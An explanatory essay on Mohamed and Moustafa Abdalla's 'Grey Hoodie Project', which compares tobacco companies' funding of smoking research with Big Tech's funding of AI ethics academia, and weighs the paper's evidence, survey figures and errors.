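# The Grey Hoodie Project: Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's comparison of Big Tech with Big Tobacco

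## What tobacco companies did to research on smoking

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by the brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, argues that large technology companies ("Big Tech") can distort academic work on AI ethics by funding it, much as cigarette companies ("Big Tobacco") distorted research on smoking. Both brothers were students when they wrote it, Mohamed in computer science at the University of Toronto and Moustafa at Harvard Medical School. They posted a first version in September 2020 and presented a revised one in May 2021 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's covert effort to recruit scientists who would dispute the harm of second-hand smoke. A grey hoodie replaces the white coat because the academics in question are technologists.

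The brothers use the tobacco record to identify four goals that research funding can serve for an industry, then look for each in the conduct of 14 technology companies. The historical half of their argument begins in the early 1950s.

### The Frank Statement

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for the American public, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" about recent studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Cigarette consumption dipped and tobacco shares fell. A year later the heads of the main cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton in New York. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers. The signatories called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration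 in our business". They said no one had proved that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and promised to help pay for research. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, people inside the companies already accepted the studies' findings.

Hill & Knowlton's main idea was to promise research. In *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, the historian Allan Brandt explains that John Hill, who ran the firm, distrusted advertising because the public knows an advertiser has something to sell, whereas science had a reputation for being disinterested. Hill and his colleagues considered attacking researchers personally and giving blanket assurances that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both as shortsighted. Hill had his staff look for scientists who doubted the link with cancer, criticised statistical methods, or had another theory of what causes the disease. In a passage quoted in PR Watch's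 *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, Brandt adds that paying for new studies also "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed".

The American sugar industry had the same idea before Hill, and set up a research foundation in 1943 to support its own position. In 1954 the cigarette companies' new research committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of internal sugar industry documents.

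### How the Council for Tobacco Research chose its projects

The companies founded that committee, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, in 1954 and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964. Its stated purpose was to fund independent scientists who studied tobacco and health. In 1986 the CTR said it had provided more than $130 million in support, which had led to nearly 2,600 publications.

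Abdalla and Abdalla accept these figures and agree that much of the research was sound, but they object to what it studied. Citing a 1994 article by Michele Bloch in *Tobacco Control*, they report that most of the CTR's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Much of it paid for basic cancer science, which posed no threat to sales as long as nobody connected it with cigarettes. The industry also sought out projects that might shift the blame for lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

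A board of respected scientists was the public face of this programme. In *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, Kenneth Warner (1991) reported on an attempt to get its 13 members to state whether smoking causes lung cancer. Four replied, and all said it does. Two more had said so in their professional publications. The other seven had not publicly disputed the industry's position, although members of a similar body in Australia had publicly rejected it. The companies could therefore use the scientists' names even when the scientists disagreed with them.

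Bero, Barnes and colleagues (1995), in *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, examined internal papers from Brown and Williamson, an American cigarette company, and its parent, British American Tobacco. They found that lawyers helped choose which outside projects to fund and that scientific merit played little role. The companies used the results for good publicity, to draw attention away from tobacco as a health danger, and to influence policymakers, sometimes secretly.

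This appears to conflict with Warner's description of independent scientists reviewing and selecting the grants, but there were probably two funding channels. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, an entry in a wiki on corporate lobbying, describes "special projects" that company lawyers handled without going through the scientific board. Abdalla and Abdalla conflate the two channels when they write that the people responsible for funding were "usually lawyers instead of scientists".

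The documents suggest that the lawyers knew what they were steering away from. They show that Brown and Williamson and its parent had recognised, more than 30 years before the 1995 series in which Bero and colleagues published, that nicotine is addictive and that tobacco smoke can cause cancer. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), the introduction to that series, also argues that a company that honestly doubted the case against cigarettes would have had no reason to fear new research. This is weaker evidence, because a cautious lawyer might avoid a risky experiment even while unsure how it would turn out.

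Tobacco companies could also use the grants in court, whatever the grantees had found. In a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the CTR had supported.

### Pressure on universities

Most of the brothers' examples of influence over whole institutions come from Mohamed's university, the University of Toronto. Law students there had helped bring criminal charges against Shoppers Drug Mart, a pharmacy chain, for selling tobacco to a minor. Imperial Tobacco, which had regularly funded the law faculty's annual conference, withheld its money in retaliation.

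The brothers also list people who held positions in both the tobacco industry and academic institutions. Robert Prichard, at different times the university's president and its dean of law, was a director of the tobacco company Imasco. Robert Parker, president and chief spokesman of the Canadian Tobacco Manufacturers' Council, sat on the board of the foundation of Women's College Hospital, a teaching hospital affiliated with the university. These conflicts of interest are weaker evidence than the case of the conference, in which Imperial Tobacco punished a university for something its students did. The brothers say only that such placements could affect a university's decisions, and they name no decision that Prichard or Parker changed. The effect they have in mind would be hard to document, since it consists largely of delay and silence on tobacco control.

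### The campaign against Stanton Glantz

Hill had ruled out attacks on individual researchers in 1953, but by the 1990s the companies were making them, mostly through other people. The best-documented target was Stanton Glantz of the University of California, San Francisco. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) reconstructs his case from about 500 industry documents and his own files. Because Glantz co-wrote this account of his own case, it is most convincing where it quotes the companies' memos.

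In 1990 Glantz and William Parmley estimated that second-hand smoke killed about 53,000 nonsmokers a year, 37,000 of them through heart disease. After the journal *Circulation* published their work in 1991, it printed three critical letters. The tobacco industry had generated all three, but only one disclosed this. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, paid a biochemist $3,867 for a fourth letter even though the journal rejected it.

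The dispute moved from Glantz's findings to his funding in 1994, when the National Cancer Institute awarded him $598,686 over three years to study how advocacy affects tobacco policy. One of the project's five parts compared tobacco companies' campaign contributions with the behaviour of the state legislators who received them. Philip Morris then drew up "Action Plan: Scientists", in which Glantz was the only researcher named. The plan was to embarrass scientists with advertisements placed by third parties, write to their deans, and ask friends in Congress to question the public funding of their work. In March 1995 an advertisement against the grant appeared in the *Washington Times* under the name of the "130/10 Club", whose operator also ran a smokers' group that Philip Morris supported. That July a House committee said in a report that such research did not belong in the institute's portfolio.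 In December a Philip Morris memo relayed an assurance that the coming spending resolution would "prohibit funding for Glantz".

Because events matched the plan, Landman and Glantz conclude that Philip Morris carried it out. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, since some of the events they cite, such as the 1991 letters, came before the plan existed. The memos about Congress are more direct evidence, because in them company staff discuss how to end the grant and whom to approach.

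Abdalla and Abdalla quote the December memo but do not mention that Glantz kept his funding. The American Cancer Society and other health organisations protested, and 29 prominent physicians and academics signed an advertisement in his defence. In April 1996 the institute's director told the House subcommittee that the institute had stopped paying for the part of the grant on campaign contributions. The institute had moved that money to the other parts of the grant, and the American Cancer Society gave Glantz $74,000 for the dropped part, so the work continued. Scientists with fewer allies may still have decided to study something else. Landman and Glantz regard that as a real danger, though it can hardly be measured from company documents.

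### Symposia, reviews and Project Whitecoat

The companies also sponsored symposia on second-hand smoke, where research favourable to them could appear, and cited the papers in their own defence. Barnes and Bero (1997), in *Scientific quality of original research articles on environmental tobacco smoke*, tested whether poor articles on the subject tended to appear in symposium proceedings, which were not peer reviewed. Abdalla and Abdalla cite this study and an earlier one of sponsored symposia to support their statement that industry events were skewed and of lower quality than others.

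A year later, Barnes and Bero studied how industry ties related to the conclusions of reviews on passive smoking. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings, and found 106 reviews of its health effects published between 1980 and 1995. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, and those by authors with tobacco industry affiliations were 88 times more likely than the others to conclude that passive smoking is harmless.

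The figure of 88 is a ratio of odds, which is much larger than a ratio of percentages when the outcome is common. Of the 31 reviews by industry-affiliated authors, 29 (94%) found passive smoking harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). That is roughly a sevenfold difference, and the association held when Barnes and Bero adjusted for the reviews' quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Their design could not show how the association arose. Money may have changed some reviewers' minds, or the companies may have picked reviewers who already agreed with them.

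Through Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris looked in the late 1980s for European scientists who had no previous connection with tobacco companies and who might testify against proposed limits on second-hand smoke. Such scientists were valuable because they would pass as independent. The Abdallas rely on the industry's papers, among them a 1987 Philip Morris document titled "Organization of Contacts with Whitecoats" and a note of a meeting of British companies in London in 1988. They write that the wider project reached government officials, heads of academia and editorial boards. SourceWatch describes some of the organisations that grew out of this work, including a Scandinavian one whose name translates as "Experts on Indoor Air".

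### How the motives became known

Abdalla and Abdalla write that the motive behind the CTR's grants stayed hidden until litigation uncovered it in 1998. That date is several years too late, since one of the three works they cite for it, a 1995 article by Bero and colleagues, had already described the lawyers' role.

Parts of the record were public earlier. In 1991 Warner quoted industry documents on a strategy to "creat[e] doubt" about whether smoking causes disease. Later, in a lawsuit over a smoker's lung cancer, H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, ordered the release of a small set of papers about the CTR. In May 1994, someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages of Brown and Williamson documents to Glantz's office, according to Wikipedia's *The Cigarette Papers*. The collection grew to about 10,000 pages over the following months, according to Times Higher Education's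 *Stubbing out the truth*. Congress had obtained some of the added documents, Brown and Williamson had released others to counter press stories, and some came from the private papers of a former chief scientist at British American Tobacco.

The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted almost all of its 19 July 1995 issue to these documents. The American Medical Association used the occasion to call on universities to refuse tobacco money. The Lancet's *AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995) was critical, noting that the national media had reported most of the findings a year earlier.

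The scale of disclosure changed in 1998, and lawsuits eventually opened millions of internal tobacco company documents. The European Environment Agency notes in a chapter on tobacco that this kind of insight is missing for most other industries, and Abdalla and Abdalla say the same of technology companies. The 1998 settlement between American states and the cigarette companies also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two related bodies. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, lists their successors, including the Philip Morris External Research Program. The order of events matters to the comparison with Big Tech because a leak was enough to reveal how the lawyers worked, before the settlement and the mass release of files.

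### Rules on tobacco money since then

According to *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens*, the exposure of the documents helped bring about the World Health Organization's 2003 Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The brothers cite it at the start of their paper, where they imagine a health conference full of speakers funded by the tobacco industry and say that no policymaker who followed the article would ask those speakers for advice.

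The article binds only governments, so universities, funders and journals have had to make their own rules. The public health schools at Harvard and Arizona barred their staff from taking tobacco money. *PLOS Medicine* has refused work funded by the industry since 2010 and the *BMJ* since 2013. Tobacco companies are still large funders of research on their newer products. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, a 2022 Cochrane review found that they had paid for every randomised trial of heated tobacco.

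The Netherlands is a recent example of how unevenly such rules develop. *Academic collaborations and public health* (Urai, 2026) traces changes in Dutch policies and attitudes towards tobacco and describes the industry's continuing influence on universities. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, which maps collaborations between tobacco companies and universities, links Philip Morris as a funder with two Dutch universities in a network that produced at least ten articles. Urai is mainly concerned that the lesson has not been applied to other industries. She writes that the World Health Organization and many academics see an "irreconcilable conflict" between tobacco companies and public health, yet many universities accept collaborations with fossil fuel companies as long as the work has some link to the energy transition.

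## The paper's four comparisons

Abdalla and Abdalla open with a thought experiment. In December 2019, more than 10,000 researchers travel to the world's largest conference on health policy, where one topic is how to deal with the harms of smoking. Tobacco companies have paid for much of the event and fund many of the speakers. Most people in public health would find this inconceivable. The brothers then replace health policy with machine learning, the effects of smoking with the ethical concerns about AI, and Big Tobacco with Big Tech. They say the result fairly describes machine learning today, and that many people in the field see no problem with it.

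The story shows that two fields treat their sponsors differently, but not that the sponsors have the same effect. After telling it in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla said that he had not yet proved any influence and that those who accept the money ought to justify it.

The brothers also see a parallel in timing. Cigarette companies turned to research when sales fell, and technology companies began to lose public trust in the second half of the 2010s. The public learned that foreign agents had used Facebook to influence the 2016 American election and, in 2018, that Cambridge Analytica, a political marketing firm, had obtained the data of more than 50 million Facebook users. Facebook then gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20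 million programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation. The Partnership on AI, the brothers' main example of a joint industry body, does not fit this pattern because it dates from September 2016, before the election and most of these scandals.

According to the brothers, funding academic research helps an embattled industry in four ways. It makes the industry look socially responsible, influences events and decisions at universities, influences what individual scientists choose to study, and helps the industry find receptive academics it can use.

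### Appearing responsible

The Grey Hoodie Project compares the Frank Statement, in which the cigarette companies promised to put health first, with the testimony that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave to Congress in April 2018. Zuckerberg said that "we didn't do enough" to prevent abuse. He promised that independent academics would study the misuse of social media in elections, and that Facebook would have no control over what they published. He did not mention internal emails, since leaked, which named Cambridge Analytica and showed that Facebook staff knew companies were breaking its rules on data collection.

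Both Facebook and the cigarette companies knew more than they admitted and offered research as part of the remedy. But Zuckerberg conceded a failure, while the cigarette companies said that no one had proved any harm. Abdalla doubts the promised independence of Facebook's research, since the company would choose the academics and could presumably drop them. Google's claim to have released more than 75 papers on responsible AI in a year is a closer match, because the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) also cited its number of publications as evidence of good faith.

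The brothers compare the CTR with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded. According to the announcement quoted by Fortune (2016), the Partnership would do research and recommend good practice, and did "not intend to lobby government". The CTR gave grants to scientists, while the Partnership brings companies, charities and universities together and publishes recommendations. On the brothers' account, respected outsiders lend their names to an industry project in both cases. They write that the Partnership's non-industry members realised that no non-profit, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and MIT, had any power in it, and that their membership served "a legitimating function".

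Their source for this, The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), supports a narrower claim. Its author, Rodrigo Ochigame, had been a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership. The words come from an internal email by one of his colleagues there, so the judgment about the ACLU's position is from someone outside the ACLU.

The email came from a dispute in late 2018. California was considering how to implement a bill that expanded the use of algorithms to score defendants before trial, and the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on it. Ochigame and his colleagues opposed such scores altogether. They thought the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could fix, and they urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to leave the Partnership. Ito stayed, but complained to a hedge fund manager that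 its members "water down stuff we try to say". He did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment.

In April 2019 the Partnership warned that risk-assessment tools were not ready to replace cash bail and called for a suspension of their use, as VentureBeat reported in an interview with its executive director, Terah Lyons. Ochigame attributed concessions on this subject to the fact that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold such tools. Facial recognition was a harder test, because all five founders worked with it.

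The Partnership published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that wanted a ban, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" and that the Partnership had not changed the attitude of member companies. Lyons replied in an interview with VentureBeat (2020) that the Partnership had done only two years of programme work and that industry practice changes slowly. She said it chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have most effect. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge as an example of progress.

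So the Partnership opposed a product its founders did not sell and stayed neutral on one they did. That fits Ochigame's account, but these are only two cases, and disagreement among the members is a more ordinary explanation. An organisation that includes both Amazon and Amnesty International will struggle to agree on a ban, and Access Now itself mentioned "radically differing views" among the members in its letter.

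Lyons had already conceded in 2019 that people might see the Partnership as a "fig leaf for industry", but said that companies "can't veto our work". The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out the rules that support this claim. Companies and non-profits must have equal numbers of seats on the board, directors do not decide the findings of individual projects, and the main corporate contributions come without conditions on which projects they fund. Such rules can be bypassed. The CTR also had a scientific board, but lawyers bypassed it to run special projects. The brothers offer no evidence that anyone has bypassed the Partnership's rules in this way.

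The Partnership on AI still depends heavily on corporate money, which made up 53% of its revenue according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Philanthropy supplied the rest. The ACLU and the MIT Media Lab were still listed as partners, which casts some doubt on the claim that such members had realised they were there for show.

### Influencing universities and events

The brothers show how much academic events rely on Big Tech's money and staff, but they describe no case of a tech company retaliating as Imperial Tobacco did against the University of Toronto's law faculty.

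NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had at least two Big Tech companies among its top-tier sponsors every year from 2015, and more than five in some recent years. The brothers also checked who organised its workshops on ethics and fairness over five years, and found that all but one had at least one organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. The exception, a 2018 workshop on AI in financial services, had the heads of AI at four big banks among its organisers. One affiliated organiser is an easy threshold to meet, since a workshop usually has several organisers, and the count does not show who chose the speakers.

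Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla expected more distance from Big Tech at FAccT, a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of computer systems, because its subject is the effect of technology on society. Google sponsored it in all three of the years they checked, and Microsoft and Facebook in two each. FAccT publishes a statement on sponsorship and financial support, but Abdalla argues that disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. He expects organisers to censor themselves for fear of losing a sponsor, even when the sponsor asks for nothing.

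That is plausible, but the brothers give no example of an organiser dropping a talk or a speaker staying away. They also have no equivalent of the studies that compared tobacco-funded symposia with other work. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that no one could do such a study for Big Tech, because there are no events without Big Tech sponsorship to use as a comparison. But a researcher could still compare authors with and without industry ties at a single conference, as Barnes and Bero did for reviews on passive smoking.

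The brothers' one example of a company deliberately shaping an event comes from Rana Foroohar's book *Don't Be Evil*. According to Foroohar, Google planned and sponsored a conference to influence policymakers as part of its executives' campaign to shift the antitrust debate, and invited a "token Google critic" to appear balanced. This resembles the tobacco symposia much more closely than a logo on the NeurIPS website does. But the event was about competition law, so it is weak evidence of how Google behaves as one of many sponsors at a scientific meeting.

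The Grey Hoodie Project uses the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, as its example of influence over an institution. The institute gets about a third of its money from industry and most of the rest from governments. Its faculty included a vice president of Google and the heads of AI groups at Uber and Nvidia. The brothers compare them to the tobacco executives who held positions around the University of Toronto. They also say the institute has "largely remained quiet" about ethical problems caused by its funders, although some of the best-known researchers on fairness work there. They add that it reduces fairness to a mathematical problem.

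Silence is hard to interpret without knowing how often comparable institutes speak up, and the brothers do not compare them. Researchers may also treat fairness mathematically because they are computer scientists. However, the ties at Vector are in one respect more direct than those in the tobacco example, because Vector's faculty included people who ran the companies' AI research and could be asked to study the consequences of that research.

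### Steering research questions

Cigarette companies paid scientists to study other causes of lung cancer and attacked those who studied smoking. In the 2020 version of the paper, the evidence for a parallel in AI is mostly a survey of how many computer science professors have taken Big Tech's money. The 2021 version could draw on evidence closer to an internal record, reported in Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (December 2020).

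Earlier that year Google had introduced a review for papers on "sensitive topics", which required its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as the analysis of faces and emotions. In at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The list of sensitive topics also included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, religion, self-driving vehicles and content recommendation systems, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). A senior manager reviewing a study of recommendation technology shortly before publication said to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". Google declined to comment.

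In a recording of a February 2021 staff meeting, Jeff Dean, who oversaw Google's research division, said that the company's research review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked a research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani said that Google needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of research that criticized it. An email described in Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) showed how the legal department had changed one of the three papers, on extracting training data from large language models. Google later said in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had updated its research review "to increase consistency and transparency".

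The lawyers' role resembles that of the lawyers at Brown and Williamson. Of the brothers' examples, this one has the best evidence that a company tried to change what scientists wrote about its products. But the scientists were Google's own employees, and an employer that edits its staff's papers has far more direct control than a sponsor has over a tenured professor. The episode therefore shows what Google wanted from research, but not that its grants achieve it. It is still relevant to academic debate because Google's researchers publish at the same conferences as academics.

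### Finding receptive academics

The precedent is Project Whitecoat. The brothers write that Big Tech uses its power "in the exact same way" and give three main examples.

Two of these concern Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The first comes from The Intercept, where Ochigame reports that Ito said he had informally advised Schmidt on which AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should fund. Ito also once asked Ochigame whether Schmidt should fund a certain professor, who later became an expert consultant to the Pentagon's innovation board, which Schmidt chaired. Abdalla and Abdalla mistakenly say that Schmidt asked Ito this question. In Ochigame's account the question came from Ito, so there is no direct evidence of what Schmidt asked for. The money would also have come from Schmidt's foundation, not Google. Any donor who supports a field takes advice on whom to fund.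 This would resemble Project Whitecoat only if Schmidt was choosing people for their views, and Ochigame does not say what Schmidt was looking for.

In the other example involving Schmidt, he cited a paper in a letter to Congress without saying that Google had funded it. This is close to what the tobacco industry did with its letters to *Circulation*. Members of Congress who did not know about the funding could not discount the paper for it. But Schmidt's omission does not show that Google recruited the paper's author or changed the conclusion.

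The third example is a professor at George Mason University. Shortly before he joined the Federal Trade Commission, he had written research that Google indirectly funded and had criticised the antitrust scrutiny of the company. The commission then dropped its case against Google. In the podcast Abdalla called the example "quite weak". Google might have funded the professor because of his views, he might have held them because of the funding, or neither may be true. Abdalla also said he had no proof that the appointment affected the case. The paper presents the episode as "another example of this recruitment" and does not mention these doubts.

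Abdalla also told the Future of Life Institute why a company would want such academics. Officials drafting a policy hear from industry, academics and the public. If industry has picked the academics, two of the three groups favour industry instead of one, and busy officials have no time to check the research themselves. An independent academic might still side with the companies, but only if the evidence supported them.

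The arithmetic holds only if industry picked every academic the officials hear from. If they also hear from a critic, the academics will disagree. A few captured academics could still do harm if their work looks disinterested, which is what John Hill had counted on. That requires officials not to know about the funding, so Schmidt's letter illustrates the argument better than the professor's appointment does.

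### Google, Oracle and the brothers' own ties

The source for both the George Mason example and Schmidt's letter is *Google Academics Inc.*, a 2017 report by a non-profit called the Campaign for Accountability. Google responded by pointing out that Oracle, a rival technology company, funded the Campaign. Abdalla finds this response revealing because, if Oracle's funding is a reason to doubt the report, Google's funding is also a reason to doubt research about Google.

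This is a fair point about consistency, and it answers anyone at Google who says funding doesn't affect credibility. But the argument also applies to the brothers. By the standard they recommend, readers should be wary of evidence against Google that a competitor paid for, and two of their three examples of receptive academics depend on such evidence. Oracle is not on their list of 14 Big Tech companies, so they would not count a professor with an Oracle grant as having taken Big Tech's money.

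Google's response to the Campaign also led the brothers to disclose their own ties in the 2020 version, so that no one could use them to discredit the work. Most of Mohamed's funding came from the Canadian government, followed by the Vector Institute, whose silence the paper criticises. He had been an intern at Google, and members of his immediate family had worked for Big Tech. Moustafa reported no conflicts. The 2021 version still discloses Mohamed's internship and funding but not his relatives' work.

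Mohamed's internship at Google would by itself count as a financial tie under the definition the brothers apply to professors. In the podcast he said it was hard to assume that exposure to Google had not affected him. He also said some people had advised him to hold the paper back until he had a job. Yet he became a critic of Google, which shows how little a tie can reveal about someone's conclusions.

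### From "is" to "can"

The brothers softened their central claim between September 2020 and April 2021. In the abstract of the 2020 version, they wrote that Big Tech "is actively distorting" academia to suit its needs. In the 2021 version, they wrote that it "can actively distort" academia, and added that they were not claiming the companies intend this, because they could not prove intent. They also softened "group-think in the fairness field" to a "concentration of influence in the ethics of AI", and replaced advice to view corporate initiatives "with cynicism" with advice to learn from other fields.

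The four headings did not change, however, and they still describe goals. That word is accurate for Big Tobacco, because the companies' own papers record what they were trying to do. For Big Tech, the brothers mostly have evidence of public conduct, and their evidence on motives is mixed. Foroohar's account of the antitrust conference describes a plan. But Ito wrote that Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair and a co-founder of DeepMind, had meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive" than whitewashing. Ito also wrote that it was "taking the trajectory that these things take". Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept.

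In November 2020, Abdalla moved between the two versions. He called influence over events "an active goal of industry", then said that "no one needs to be acting maliciously" for research funding to have an effect. The second position is easier to defend, and others in the field share it. At a NeurIPS panel that December, the computer scientist Rediet Abebe said that one person might keep funding and work separate, but that when many researchers take money from the same source "there's going to be a communal shift", VentureBeat reported.

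Three of the four goals can be restated as effects, which do not require evidence of intent. A company gains a better reputation from funding ethics research whatever its reasons. Conference organisers can grow cautious, and researchers can drift towards questions that attract grants, without anyone at the company wanting it. Showing these second and third effects would still require evidence that some decision or research question had changed. The fourth goal cannot be restated this way, because looking for receptive academics and using them is deliberate. For this comparison, the brothers most need internal documents like those that exposed Project Whitecoat.

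## How grants could steer research, and how many academics take them

Abdalla and Abdalla could not prove intent, so they offer three explanations of how money could change research without anyone planning it.

A company's grant reviewers have their own idea of what AI ethics is and how to solve its problems, and they may favour proposals that share it. The brothers think the usual view in Big Tech is that better technology can fix social problems. A reviewer who holds that view will probably see more merit in a proposal to make face recognition equally accurate for everyone than in one to study whether the police should use it at all.

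Because professors need grants, they may also adjust their research questions to match what they see companies fund, without necessarily changing their beliefs.

Repeated exposure may change beliefs. Someone who spends a fellowship or a few internships among company researchers, in pleasant circumstances, may come to see the company's view of ethics as the normal one. The brothers expect this influence to be subconscious, and do not claim that a graduate fellowship will consciously bias a professor ten years later. Subconscious influence is hard to test because researchers who have absorbed a company's view would deny it as sincerely as those who have not.

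Some early readers of the paper thought peer review was enough protection, but the brothers answered that researchers in medicine and public health also have peer review and still worry about conflicts of interest. A more direct answer is that reviewers judge the papers they receive and can do nothing about papers that were never written. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on AI companies' money in philosophy, extends the worry to a field where readers can check every argument for themselves. A grant from Anthropic cannot make a sound argument unsound, but a philosopher with ties to industry may neglect some important questions, or discuss weak objections at length and dismiss strong ones in a few sentences.

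### Industrial selection

Philosophers of science call the explanation about funders' preferences "industrial selection". *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. The money helps those scientists publish, and their publications help them get senior positions, where they have more say over the field. In the paper's example, drug companies funding research on anti-arrhythmic drugs, which treat irregular heartbeats, supported only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent because of that support.

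Company grants can shift the balance of research without changing any researcher's mind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 researchers study the harms of AI, 50 by looking for technical fixes and 50 by asking whether anyone should deploy the systems. Each publishes one paper a year without company money and two with it. Companies fund 30 of the researchers who look for fixes and 10 of the others. Those looking for fixes then publish 80 papers (30 × 2 + 20) and the others publish 60 (10 × 2 + 40). Technical fixes account for 80 of the 140 papers, or 57%, instead of the 50% they would without company money.

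If the next 100 researchers choose between the two approaches in proportion to the papers they read, and companies fund the same fraction of each group as before, the imbalance grows and the favoured approach reaches 64%.

In the same example, 75% of funded researchers' papers are about technical fixes, compared with 33% of everyone else's. That gap could also appear if the grants had changed researchers' minds, so a correlation between funding and content cannot show which explanation is right. The example also depends on grants raising output. If funded researchers published no more than their colleagues and got no more attention, the split would stay even.

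### The faculty survey

To find out how many academics take Big Tech's money, the brothers looked up computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They left out emeritus and teaching-only staff, which left 267 people. From personal websites and CVs, they recorded whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from one of the 14 companies ("direct funding"). They also recorded whether a company had paid for any of the professor's graduate or postdoctoral work, or had ever employed the professor, including as an intern or consultant. They counted any of these as a "financial tie". They classed professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

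Many professors published too little about themselves to be classified, and the brothers' percentages leave them out. The ranges in the table include them. The low end of each range is the percentage if none of them had taken the money, and the high end is the percentage if all of them had.

| Faculty | Direct funding, where known | Possible range | Financial tie, where known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
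| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29–73% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47–91% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36–74% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56–93% |
| With an AI ethics paper (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39–71% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65–98% |

Even the low ends of these ranges are substantial. At least 32 of the 49 professors with an ethics paper had some financial tie to the companies whose products they might study. The brothers go further and write that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". That claim is about the present, but the survey covers whole careers, so a small award from 15 years ago counts the same as a laboratory that depends on company grants today. The 58% also leaves out the 16 ethics professors whose funding the brothers could not determine, so the share among all the ethics professors may not be a majority.

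The survey also does not show that companies single out ethicists. Professors with an ethics paper were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general. The brothers included the AI group because companies might be funding AI research whether or not it concerns ethics. Financial ties were somewhat more common in the ethics group (97% against 88%), but that group had only 33 people, and the gap would disappear if three more of them had no tie.

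The paper's table of AI professors' financial ties by university mistakenly repeats the figures for ethics professors in the rows for Stanford and Berkeley. As a result, the four universities add up to 61 professors with ties, 6 without and 36 unknown, while the stated totals are 75, 10 and 50. The totals are probably correct, because subtracting Toronto and MIT from them leaves 62 people, the same number of AI professors that another table lists for Stanford and Berkeley.

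The survey's choice of people is a bigger problem than this slip. It covers only computer scientists and counts anyone with a single ethics paper as working on ethics, so it includes people who mainly work on other topics and misses the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who write about AI. The brothers acknowledge that four elite universities cannot represent all of academia.

In a smaller count outside computer science, the Abdallas searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries on machine learning and topics such as fairness, bias and ethics. They found 17 by academics or industry researchers that dealt with AI's effects on society. Ten (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to Big Tech, though the share of individual authors with ties could be much lower.

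Both counts record academics' ties to companies but not what the academics wrote, so they do not show whether the ties changed the research. Barnes and Bero, by contrast, could compare reviewers' ties with their conclusions about passive smoking. The Abdallas' figures do show that the conditions for influence exist, since many professors have competed for company grants, and most of those with known histories have had some exposure to a company.

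### Later counts

Mohamed Abdalla later helped run a larger survey. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) studied natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In a collection of 78,187 papers, the share with an author from a large technology company rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. The researchers also chose one author at random from each paper at the field's main conference in 2022 and searched for those authors' CVs. Among faculty members with information online, 66% had received industry funding.

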